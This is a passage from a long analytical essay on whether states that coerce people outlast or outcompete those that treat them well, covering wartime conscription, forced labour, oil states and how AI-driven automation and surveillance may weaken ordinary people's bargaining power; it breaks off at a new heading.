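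Ukraine had more volunteers than it could equip in February 2022, but it also barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving. As volunteers became scarce, it lowered the minimum conscription age from 27 to 25 in April 2024 and began recruiting convicts that May. The mobilisation law passed that spring set no limit on how long a conscript had to serve. Officers seized men of military age in the street. In early 2025 the government offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias (about $24,000) for a one-year contract, but the Associated Press reported that fewer than 500 had signed up in the first two months.

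In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that two million people were avoiding mobilisation. After Ukraine let men aged 18 to 22 go abroad in August 2025, nearly 100,000 crossed into Poland within about two months, according to Polish border guards. A free country fighting for its survival could not sustain four years of war with willing soldiers alone. How soldiers were treated still mattered. Brigades with a good reputation recruited their own volunteers, and some soldiers who had left one unit without permission joined another with better commanders.

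The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in January 2026 that up to 325,000 Russian soldiers had died, against 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainians. Russia was the attacker for most of the war, which explains some of the difference, so the figures do not isolate the effect of how it treats its soldiers. Russia has more than three times as many people as Ukraine, so it could lose over twice as many soldiers and keep fighting, as long as it could afford to replace them.

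### How far have drones replaced soldiers?

Ukraine has used drones to make up for its shortage of soldiers and shells. Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that drones accounted for more than 80% of the enemy targets Ukrainian forces destroyed. Robert Brovdi, who commands the separate drone branch, said in 2025 that the branch made up about 2% of the armed forces but hit around a third of the targets. A few skilled people can now do much of the killing that once took many gunners and infantry.

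Drone operators have to be good at their work, and the Ukrainian and Russian armies both have reasons to treat them well. Ukraine gives units points for confirmed hits, which they can exchange for more drones. Russia has built up an elite drone organisation, Rubicon, with better equipment than ordinary units, but still sends poorly trained infantry into assaults. The colonial empires made a similar division between people they treated well and people they treated badly.

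Drones have not removed the need for infantry. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked near Kharkiv using only flying drones and ground robots, but such attacks remained rare over the following year. In the autumn of 2025, Russian soldiers entered the city of Pokrovsk in twos and threes through gaps that Ukraine lacked the infantry to close. Drones also make infantry service more frightening, because a soldier may spend weeks in a hole that he cannot safely leave in daylight.

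Commanders can now also watch their own men from the air. In October 2025 the independent Russian outlet Verstka published accounts of officers killing their own soldiers for refusing orders, in some cases by dropping explosives on them from drones. An officer who once had to stand behind his men with a pistol can now threaten them from several kilometres away, which makes soldiers easier to coerce even where an army still needs them.

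## Do coercive states fail sooner than others?

A coercive power can win its wars and still decay from within. If oppression slowly ruins states, competition could in the long run reward powers that treat people well, even though slavery, colonial empires and Stalin's army all succeeded for a time. Researchers can test this using lists of hundreds of states that no longer exist and data on the output of modern dictatorships.

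### Two theories of collapse

In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp (2025) argues that extraction makes states fragile because rulers and their allies take more over time and fight over the spoils, while their impoverished subjects have little reason to save the state during a drought or an invasion. Kemp's essay *The rewards of ruin* cites a review of 28 premodern states, which were on average more than three quarters of the way to the greatest possible inequality, where one person owns everything beyond bare subsistence. Skeletons suggest that ordinary people were often healthier after a collapse. Italians had been growing taller before Rome's rise, but under the empire they were about 8 centimetres shorter than if that trend had continued.

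This is good evidence that empires harmed their subjects, but weaker evidence that the harm caused them to fall. Even in Rome's best years, people outside the empire were taller than people inside it, yet Rome kept conquering its healthier neighbours for centuries.

Peter Turchin's *Ultrasociety* (2016) gives competition a larger role. It argues that war favoured large groups, which needed a chain of command. The men at the top used it to enrich themselves, and many claimed to be gods. But in a text reposted by the blog Isegoria, Turchin writes that force alone could not hold a society together and that early despotic states often did not outlast their founders. States that limited their rulers' power eventually replaced the despotic ones. In a passage quoted in Darwinian Business' *Cooperate To Compete* (2016), Turchin concludes that war created despotic states "and then destroyed them,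 replacing them with better, more equal societies".

Records of human sacrifice fit this account fairly well. Whitehouse, François and colleagues report in *Was There Ever an Axial Age?* that fewer than 10% of small-scale societies in their data practised it, compared with over 80% of complex chiefdoms and early states, and that it became rare again among very large states. They argue that beyond a certain size, societies have to become more egalitarian to survive. But they note that the Incas built a very large empire with few limits on their rulers, and that the Spaniards who conquered it were in many ways more oppressive. A state can also give up its worst practices and keep others that are nearly as bad. Rome's senate banned human sacrifice in 97 BCE, when Italy probably had about a million slaves.

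### How long states last

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, used a method doctors use to study death to estimate how a state's risk of ending changes with its age. If the risk were constant at 0.5% a year, states would last 200 years on average, and an old state would be no more fragile than a new one. An earlier study of 42 empires had found a constant risk. Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states and found that the risk rose steeply over a state's first two centuries or so, then levelled off.

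Scheffer and his co-authors list extraction as a possible reason for the rise in risk, along with environmental damage, inequality and growing complexity, but they did not test which of these was responsible. The levelling off is also hard to explain if extraction simply accumulates, because the risk should then keep rising. Perhaps the most fragile states had already ended by then.

*The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) cannot easily show whether coercive states die younger, because it has no non-coercive states to compare them with. It defines a state as a set of institutions that "coercively extract resources" from a population, so every state it lists is coercive to some degree. It leaves out city-states, some of which shared power among their citizens. The dates are also hard to interpret, because the dataset counts Rome's change from republic to empire as an end, as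 well as coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another, even though these coups may have changed little for peasants.

The largest states also fell sooner than the average state. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes Kemp's figures of 155 years for the largest states and 326 for the average one. Large empires may have been more extractive, but they were also harder to govern from one capital, which could explain the difference. Even 155 years is longer than a few generations, which seems a reasonable limit for "eventually".

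In *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020) compared states more directly, scoring 30 premodern ones on whether rulers accepted limits, provided public goods, taxed fairly and punished corrupt officials. The more authoritarian states kept their main policies for 152 years on average and the better-governed ones for 166. The authoritarian states had more tax revolts and succession crises, as Turchin would expect. But the better-governed states collapsed more severely when they fell, often with a large loss of population and farming. Blanton and his colleagues suggest that these states had tied towns, markets and ethnic groups more closely together, so more of society broke down when leaders betrayed people's trust.

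The 14-year gap is not statistically significant, but the sample is small enough that it could hide a large difference. If lifespans within each group had a standard deviation of 100 years, the averages of two groups of 15 would have to differ by about 75 years to be significant. The scores also reflect how states treated taxpayers more than how they treated the whole population. For example, the Roman Empire and Venice are among the better-governed cases, but both traded in slaves.

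Archaeologists have found a somewhat clearer pattern in early Mexico. In *Sustainability and duration of early central places in prehispanic Mesoamerica*, Feinman, Carballo and colleagues (2023) used signs such as open plazas, palaces and lavish tombs to judge how widely each of 24 towns and cities shared power. Places that shared power tended to remain the main centre of their region for longer. Monte Albán, which had no large central palace early on, lasted 1,300 years. But some centres that shared power did not last long, and only two of the 24 show clear signs of strong personal rule.

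These states are not independent trials either, because they copied one another and sometimes fell together when trade broke down or an invader arrived. A successor may also keep the methods of the state that collapsed. The harsh Qin dynasty lasted only 15 years after it conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BCE. The Han dynasty that followed taxed more lightly but kept much of Qin's administration, including forced labour, and ruled for about four centuries. The Han emperors were still autocrats, although defenders of the hopeful claim can point to Qin's quick fall and the Han's milder laws.

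Relief can also keep a coercive state going. According to *Navigating polycrisis*, the Ottoman Empire survived the crisis of the late sixteenth century partly because it distributed water and food to people in need, and partly because it could still crush rebellions. Many of its subjects died, but the state lasted another three centuries.

### What the Gulag produced

The Soviet Union ran one of the largest systems of forced labour in modern history. Around 18 million people passed through the camps and labour colonies of the Gulag between 1930 and Stalin's death in 1953, and at least 1.5 million died there. *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, uses the camp administration's records to examine what the state gained from the labour.

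The camps could send people to places where free workers would have demanded very high wages, such as the goldfields of Kolyma in the far north-east. But prisoners were often too hungry or ill to work well, and the camps needed about one guard for every ten of them. In construction, prisoners produced an estimated half to two thirds as much as free workers. The state also wasted much of this labour. At least 12,000 prisoners died digging the White Sea–Baltic Canal, which was finished in under two years but was too shallow for most seagoing ships.

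Camp managers soon found that they needed rewards. In the 1930s, each day worked by a prisoner who exceeded the quota could count as more than one day of the sentence. Stalin objected in 1938 that this freed the best workers first. A good engineer with a ten-year sentence who earned an extra day for every day worked would leave after five years. The government abolished the system in 1939, and managers turned to extra food, cash bonuses and harsher punishment. After the war the government gradually restored early release, and in 1950 it introduced wages in most camps. In their chapter on Norilsk, an Arctic mining camp, Leonid Borodkin and Simon Ertz write that managers combined pay and force because neither was enough alone. This combination fits Fenoaltea's distinction between work that needs care and work that needs exertion, because Norilsk needed both skilled metalworkers and men to dig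 frozen ground.

Three weeks after Stalin died, the Soviet government announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million of the Gulag's 2.5 million prisoners. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police for years and knew what the camps cost, cancelled some of their largest projects and handed mines and factories to civilian ministries. Strikes at Norilsk and Vorkuta that summer made the remaining camps harder to run. The state later kept Norilsk going by paying free workers extra to live there. Officials had known for years that the camps performed poorly, but Stalin wanted them, and no foreign rival could make him close them. This inefficient form of coercion therefore lasted for more than two decades and ended largely because Stalin died.

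### Forced labour in wartime Germany

Germany faced far more immediate competition. Mark Spoerer and Jochen Fleischhacker estimated in *Forced Laborers in Nazi Germany* (2002) that 13.5 million foreigners worked there during the war, the great majority under compulsion. By the autumn of 1944, nearly 8 million were working there, more than a fifth of the workforce, according to Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). They replaced German men who had gone to the front.

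Forced labourers' output depended heavily on how Nazi Germany treated them. French civilians often worked nearly as well as Germans, while concentration-camp prisoners typically produced half as much as Germans or less. Firms usually paid the SS 4 to 6 marks a day for each camp prisoner. At 4 marks, a prisoner who did half as much work as a German cost the same per unit of output as a German paid 8 marks. Spoerer concludes that most firms used forced labour because they could not get other workers, and seldom because it was especially cheap.

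Nazi ideology made Germany's shortage of workers worse. By early 1942 Germany had let about two million Soviet prisoners die, just as its factories were running out of men. The regime then brought in millions of Soviet civilians, and some employers persuaded it to feed them better. Others used what Tooze calls "performance feeding", which took food from workers who fell short of the norm and gave it to those who exceeded it. This could raise output for a while, but it starved the weakest.

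Forced labour still helped Germany to fight for longer, because its economy would have struggled to keep so many men in uniform without foreign workers. Those workers would probably have produced more if they had been treated better, which supports the weak version of the hopeful claim. But Germany lost to a coalition with far more people, oil and factories, whose main members included Stalin's Soviet Union.

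### Why the Soviet Union fell

The Soviet collapse in 1991 looks like the best modern example of a coercive power losing a long competition. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after adjusting for investment and education. The United States was much richer, so it could match Soviet military spending with a smaller share of its income. Soviet leaders knew they were falling behind, which was one reason Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms in 1985.

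But the Soviet Union had closed most of the Gulag thirty years earlier, and most Soviet workers in the 1980s could change jobs. The economy's main problem was central planning, which gave managers little reason to innovate or to use materials well. Central planning depends on coercion, because the state has to stop people from trading freely, but a dictatorship can exist without central planning. A fall in the price of oil, the country's main export, also hurt the economy in the mid-1980s.

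The Soviet state fell after it had become less oppressive, which fits poorly with the idea that oppression brought it down directly. Gorbachev allowed contested elections, loosened censorship and declined to use force to save the governments of Eastern Europe when people crossed the Berlin Wall. China's leaders had sent troops against protesters in Beijing five months earlier, and their party still rules. A more ruthless Soviet government might have lasted decades longer despite a stagnant economy.

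Most of the fifteen countries that replaced the Soviet Union did not become stable democracies. Uzbekistan kept making students, teachers and doctors pick cotton every autumn, and the International Labour Organization reported the end of systematic forced labour there only after the 2021 harvest. Clothing companies had been boycotting Uzbek cotton, and a new president wanted foreign investment. In this case, competition worked against coercion because customers abroad objected to forced labour.

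### Does democracy make countries richer?

If democracies grow faster, they might win in the end without having to outlive every dictatorship. Robert Barro's *Democracy and Growth* (1996) had found a weakly negative effect of democracy overall. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, which covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They noticed that countries tend to become democratic after a recession. A simple comparison therefore confuses the effect of democracy with the effect of a bad economy, so they included each country's recent income:

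*y*ₜ = *βD*ₜ + *γ*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*₂*y*ₜ₋₂ + *γ*₃*y*ₜ₋₃ + *γ*₄*y*ₜ₋₄ + *α* + *δ*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of GDP per head in year *t*, and *D*ₜ is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. *α* covers permanent differences between countries, *δ*ₜ covers events that affect the whole world in one year, and *ε*ₜ is the remainder. Democracy raises GDP per head by about 0.79% in the first year (*β*). The four *γ* terms add up to about 0.963, so most of each gain carries over into later years. The gains accumulate to 0.79% / (1 − 0.963) ≈ 21%, most of it within 25 years.

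A country might still become democratic just as its prospects improve for some other reason. To deal with this, the economists also predicted a country's change of regime from waves of democratisation among its neighbours, such as the one in Latin America in the 1980s. The results were similar. This method fails if a wave also raises growth directly, for example by opening regional trade. Markus Eberhardt's *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (2022) found that the effect varied widely between countries and was smaller on average.

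Dictatorships may exaggerate their growth, which makes the comparison harder. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) compared reported growth with the growth of night-time light seen from satellites, and found that autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. Martínez estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstate annual growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 4% might be reported as 5.4%. The gap was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate, which suggests that it isn't only due to differences in how much light economies use. If dictators exaggerate and their elected successors do not, Acemoglu and his co-authors may have underestimated how much democracy adds to growth.

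Better innovation is one possible explanation for the gain, but *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reports mixed evidence. One study of 132 countries found that autocracies innovate less, while two others found no such link.

A gain of about 20% is large, but it stops growing after a few decades. A democracy whose economy is 60% as large as its rival's would reach 72% of the rival's size and then stay behind unless it had some other advantage. So the estimate supports the weak version of the hopeful claim much better than the strong one.

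The number of democracies has also depended on who won the last great war. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, counts 28 countries that had competitive elections and let all men vote after the First World War, or 42% of sovereign states. By 1940 only 13 were left. The share recovered after the Allied victory and reached about 60% in the early 2000s, after the Soviet Union fell. Many governments were presumably copying whichever powers looked strongest, so they might have copied Germany if it had won in the 1940s.

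### China's growth

China's economy officially grew by over 9% a year for the four decades after 1978, with no move to democracy. The true rate was probably lower. One study of tax records concluded that officials had overstated growth by nearly two percentage points a year after 2008. But exaggeration cannot explain most of the rise, because China built the world's second-largest economy and hundreds of millions of people escaped extreme poverty.

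China's growth began when the government coerced farmers less. Under Mao, rural households worked in communes and had little to gain from extra effort. From the late 1970s, they could farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota. Justin Yifu Lin (1992) credited this change with nearly half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984. The state later let villagers work in the cities, though it denied most of them the schools and health care that registered residents received. China's growth supports the view that people produce more when they can keep more, but it also shows that a ruling party can let them keep more without granting political rights.

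Other planned economies made similar changes. Their average score on an index of economic freedom that Boix uses rose from about 4 out of 10 in 1980 to 7 in the early 2000s. Competition evidently pushed them to adopt markets, but China and Vietnam did so without adopting elections.

China is still much poorer per head than democratic Taiwan or South Korea. This matters less for its strength, because China has over four times as many people as the United States and could match the American economy with a quarter of American income per head. Prosperity has not made the state give up coercion either. Since 2017 it has detained hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and has put many more into work programmes they cannot safely refuse.

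### Coercion that survives

North Korea has lasted since 1948, already longer than the Soviet Union did, which makes it the hardest case for anybody who thinks that mistreatment must destroy a state within a few generations. At first it was at least as industrialised as South Korea, which was also a dictatorship until 1987, but the Bank of Korea now puts North Korean income per head at about a thirtieth of the South's. A famine in the 1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, and a United Nations inquiry estimated in 2014 that 80,000 to 120,000 people were in political prison camps.

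North Korea has fallen far behind in economic competition, but its regime has survived. Its rulers reward the officers and officials who could overthrow them, and punish whole families for one member's disloyalty. China supplies food and fuel because it does not want a collapse on its border. North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. In the terms of MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a state with such protection can fall a long way behind and still survive.

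The Gulf monarchies have survived in much greater comfort. They are rentier states, which rely mainly on income from resources such as oil and need little tax from their people's work. Citizens receive public jobs, housing and subsidies but have very little political power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, citizens make up about a tenth of the population, and migrants do most of the work. Under the *kafala* system, a migrant's right to stay has traditionally depended on one employer.

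Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang (2016) studied a reform that partly ended this dependence in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*. In 2011 the UAE began to let migrants change employers when their contracts expired, without the old employer's permission. The earnings of workers who gained this right rose by more than 10%, and fewer of them left the country. But firms hired fewer new migrants and paid them less, since they could no longer count on keeping them at low wages. The old rule had therefore held down wages, as the economics of coercion predicts, but removing it helped existing workers partly at the expense of prospective migrants.

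Private coercers are doing well too. In 2024 the ILO estimated the annual profit from forced labour at $236 billion, 37% more than its estimate ten years earlier. Profit per victim had risen from about $8,300 to nearly $10,000. Forced commercial sex brought in almost three quarters of the total. These figures leave out the 3.9 million people whom states force to work, for example in prisons or as conscripts on building sites.

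Competition has not been steadily removing autocracies lately. V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that rates political systems, reported in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. India, which V-Dem calls an electoral autocracy, accounts for about 18 percentage points of that figure. Many of today's autocracies also treat most people far better than Stalin did.

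### Oil and the need for taxpayers

Rulers who can live on oil have less reason to bargain with their people, as was true of the Spanish kings with their American silver. Blanton and his co-authors found that, among 30 premodern states, those that lived on taxes, labour and military service from ordinary people had much better government than those whose rulers controlled their own sources of wealth. Von Knebel describes another reason why oil states stay authoritarian. Factory owners can move their money abroad if voters tax them too heavily, but oilfield owners cannot, so they have more to fear from democracy.

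Michael Ross argued in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depend on oil exports are less democratic than similar countries without them. Oil revenue lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for police. Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) improved the test by using the size of oil discoveries, which depends partly on geology and luck. It found that larger discoveries led to less democracy over the following decades.

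Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on oil or minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. When they looked separately at the years after nationalisation, oil did seem to make democracy less likely. Their reply is plausible because the theory is about money that reaches the ruler, who can use it to pay for police.

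Oil income has not had this effect in Norway. The state takes 78% of oil companies' profits and puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth around $2 trillion. Governments normally spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, so they still need taxes from people's work, and voters can remove a government that wastes the money. But when Norway made its first big oil discovery in 1969, it already had honest courts, strong trade unions and a long habit of taxing its citizens, and all adults had had the vote since 1913. Most Gulf states already had a ruling family in control when they found oil, and they may be the more relevant precedent if AI gives governments a similar income that needs few workers.

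## How does AI change the returns to good treatment and to coercion?

A ruler with oil revenue can do without taxpayers but still needs officials to run the country and soldiers who will follow orders. AI could do much of their work as well. An AI-equipped power, which uses AI for a large share of its production, administration, policing or fighting, could therefore depend on very few of the people it governs.

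AI can make people's willing cooperation less valuable to a power, because machines can do the same work. It can also make guarding people cheaper, because software can watch them. Cheaper guarding makes coercion more profitable, but if people's work loses enough value, neither paying them wages nor coercing them will be profitable.

### Wages, coercion or neglect

Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, which leaves the employer 40, while a coerced worker produces 70 and costs 15 to feed and 25 to guard, which leaves 30. With these numbers, an employer who cares only about money will pay wages.

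| | Employer's gain from a free worker | Employer's gain from a coerced worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 − 60 = 40 | 70 − 15 − 25 = 30 | Wages |
| AI cuts the guarding cost to 5 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 70 − 15 − 5 = 50 | Coercion |
| AI also makes the output ten times cheaper | None: output of 10 cannot cover subsistence of 15 | 7 − 15 − 5 = −13 | Neglect |

Coercion is more profitable once guarding costs less than 15, even though a coerced worker still produces 30% less. In the bottom row, nobody can live on the highest wage an employer could afford, and a coerced worker produces less than he eats. The result is neglect, where people are left without support because neither employing nor coercing them is profitable. East Germany let its pensioners leave the country for much the same reason.

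Neglect follows only if food stays expensive. If AI also made food ten times cheaper, a person could live on 1.5. An employer could then pay a free worker 6 and keep 4, compared with 0.5 from a coerced worker. But if the cost of guarding also fell to 0.5, the employer would keep 5 from a coerced worker, and coercion would again be more profitable. The outcome therefore depends on how the value of people's work changes relative to the cost of keeping them alive and guarding them.

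People whose work nobody needs may be better or worse off than people who are forced to work. If machines had been able to gather rubber, Leopold's companies would have had no reason to send sentries into Congolese villages. But the Banda Islanders were not safe even though the Dutch East India Company needed only their nutmeg, not their work. People whose work isn't needed are probably safest if they also have nothing that a stronger power wants.

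### Why people could lose their bargaining power

Ben Garfinkel, who later worked on *Anarchy as Architect*, predicted in 2021 that democracy would probably recede over the next several centuries. Nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and democracy has been spreading for only about two hundred. Some ancient Greek cities were fairly democratic for about as long before they stopped being democracies.

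Garfinkel's more interesting argument uses a theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites accepted elections. Landowners had a lot to fear from poor voters, because a government can easily divide up an estate. Factory owners had less to fear, because a factory is harder to divide and they could invest abroad. They also gained from the public schools that voters wanted. Refusing people the vote became riskier as they crowded into cities and served in mass armies.

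Automation could undo both changes. Once machines do the work and the fighting, people gain nothing by striking or refusing to serve. Those without jobs would live on welfare payments or investments, so they would probably vote for more redistribution, which would give the rich nothing in return. Garfinkel admits that theories like this one are very hard to confirm. A reader also objected that some trends continue after two centuries, and that nobody has counted how many reversed. This weakens the forecast, but not the argument about automation.

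*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. It argues that a state or firm that lives on income from AI loses its reason to invest in ordinary people, just as many oil states neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect firms to freeze entry-level hiring first and then lay off people at higher and higher levels. Since wealth would matter more than talent, people who start without wealth would have little chance of catching up.

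In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar breakdown but treats it as an unlikely extreme. In that case, elites would have reason to dismantle public education and none to pay for a universal basic income. Carvalho adds that people who have to compete with AI may stop learning difficult skills, which would make them even easier to replace.

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the argument to how a state runs day to day. Most tax would come from AI profits, and software would replace officials who now use their discretion. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that few citizens could follow. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each office that automates becomes cheaper and faster. The paper argues that people overlook how much of their influence comes from being needed, because no state has ever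 managed without them.

But powers also needed slaves and serfs, and still coerced them, so being needed helped people mainly when they could also leave, organise or vote. It is harder to say whether people with secure votes would lose them after losing their jobs to AI.

Von Knebel expects that elites might withdraw public education once it stops being useful to them, but gives a reason to think they would do so slowly. Public education took decades to produce benefits, and these were spread so widely that no single factory owner had much reason to support it. If elites extended schooling for reasons other than their immediate individual interests, they may not rush to withdraw it.

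Voters could also act before they lose their leverage, for example by taking a public stake in AI profits, as Norway did with oil. Supporting people may also become very cheap. If AI made an economy ten times as large, a state could give everyone today's average income for a tenth of the economy's output. An elite would need only a little goodwill to do that, but the recipients couldn't force it to continue.

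### Would people's work become worthless?

Wages might not collapse even if AI could do everything. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every useful kind of work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. But compute always has other uses. A person who does a job frees the compute that the job would have taken, so the wage settles at

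wage = *A* × *k*

where *k* is the compute needed to do that person's work and *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute could produce elsewhere. Some work, such as live performance or hospitality, may stay with people because it pays less than this and so isn't worth automating.

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot fall below their level before AI. In his proof, a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces as much there as it did before AI. If these workers had been contributing less than that to the AI economy, the move would raise total output. That is impossible if a competitive market was already using everyone as productively as it could, so they must have been earning at least as much as before AI.

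Individual workers could still lose badly, because the proof covers only workers' total pay. People's wages may drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task that only they could do. Restrepo also concedes that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land and energy. The proof further assumes that people could leave and keep what they produced, which coercers spend money to prevent.

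Even well-paid workers would earn a small share of total income in such an economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 8 × 10²⁷ for eight billion people. If machines performed 10³⁰ and people were paid the value of the compute their brains could supply, wages would make up only 0.8% of income. A government could then exempt every worker from tax and lose little revenue. So workers may lose their bargaining power, as Drago and Laine argue, even if wages hold up, as Restrepo argues.

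### What has happened to jobs so far

Employment data do not yet show that people in general are losing their value to employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment grew by about 4% in the most AI-exposed fifth of jobs, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

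Young people did much worse, with employment among those aged 22 to 25 falling by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and rising by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with 15% lower a year earlier. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay showed no similar gap. The declines were concentrated in jobs where AI mainly replaces human tasks. Where AI mainly helps people with their work, employment was stable or growing, especially for experienced workers.

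Drago and Laine expected a freeze in entry-level hiring, followed by wider layoffs, but these data show no sign of the wider layoffs. AI may not explain the whole gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Still, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against interest rates, one of the main alternative explanations. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

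Experienced workers may be safer because they have tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. If firms stop hiring beginners, fewer people will acquire it. Those who already have it could bargain well for some years, but their employers would also have more reason to automate what they do.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence that AI helps governments control people comes from China in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) searched about three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those between facial-recognition firms and police or other security agencies. It compared these contracts with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

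Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest, so places with a lot of police AI also tend to have a lot of unrest. This makes the technology's effect on unrest hard to measure. Thunder, rain and poor visibility affect whether a protest happens on a given day, so the researchers tested whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

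One standard deviation more police AI in China cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by about a quarter, with a 95% range from roughly zero to a half. More AI combined with more high-resolution cameras cut it by about half, while cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce unrest, which is evidence against the explanation that well-run places buy more technology and have fewer protests. However, the police may have introduced other measures along with the AI. Beraja and his co-authors do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

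A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The study does not total the cost of the software and cameras, but the change in hiring fits with machines replacing guards.

Repression also helped the AI industry. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Guards and prisons are usually a pure expense for a ruler, but some of this spending on control also paid for technology that China could sell.

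### Surveillance since 2025

For most of history, surveillance required people to read letters and listen to calls. In 1989 the Stasi employed about one full-time officer for every 180 East Germans. Software now does much of this work, and facial recognition can identify people in a crowd. The Insider, an independent Russian news outlet, reports that programs transcribe Russians' phone calls in real time and that the authorities match phone locations with footage from face-recognition cameras.

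CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, reports that Russia uses facial recognition to stop past protesters from reaching the next protest. Iran uses it to find protesters and women who break its rules on wearing the hijab. If people expect the police to recognise them, fewer will turn up, so the deterrent can work without many arrests.

Language models also make surveillance systems easier to build. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned the accounts of users who had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. In promotional material that ChatGPT drafted for them, the users said the tool's reports could go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. OpenAI caught these users because they relied on its service, and it could not have banned someone who ran an open model on their own computers.

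Governments that can't build AI surveillance systems can buy them. China is the largest exporter, according to an article quoted in Schneier's *Chinese Surveillance and AI* (2025). Elected governments use these systems too. *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 12*, from the Human Rights Foundation, reports thousands of facial-recognition cameras in India and warns that the courts may let police track peaceful protesters without limits. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses how much AI has reduced the cost and labour of mass surveillance. So a democracy that builds such a system to fight crime also lowers the cost of repression for any later government.

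Recent evidence shows what governments have bought and tried more clearly than how well it works. No study of language models yet matches the Chinese study in measuring how much unrest the technology prevents. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* points out that the record remains incomplete because these systems are kept secret and victims run risks by reporting them.

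### Monitoring at work

Employers have been adopting similar tools. In February 2025 the OECD published a survey of more than 6,000 managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff. In the United States 90% of managers said their firm used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Many of these tools are fairly simple, but a firm that already records its employees' calls and keystrokes can easily have AI analyse them.

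Close monitoring can weaken employees' position even if they are free to quit. An employer who cannot see who is idling may pay above the market rate so that workers fear losing the job. Once software records every idle minute, the employer has less reason to pay extra. Amazon's French warehouses recorded when a worker's scanner had been inactive for more than ten minutes. In December 2023 France's data protection authority fined the company €32 million, partly because it found this too intrusive.

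Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it did increase stress. This is more consistent with Fenoaltea's view that pressure spoils careful work than with Dari-Mattiacci's view that closer monitoring makes force more useful. But most of the workers in these samples could resign, so the results may not apply to people who can't.

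Scam compounds in South-East Asia provide a more direct test. The United Nations estimated in 2023 that criminal groups were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to defraud strangers online. Reuters reported in September 2025 that people who had worked in such compounds had routinely used ChatGPT to write their messages. Winning a stranger's trust in a foreign language takes a lot of care, which should be hard to force from captives. When AI supplies the fluency and charm, a coercer needs less of the captives' goodwill.

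### Police and soldiers who might refuse

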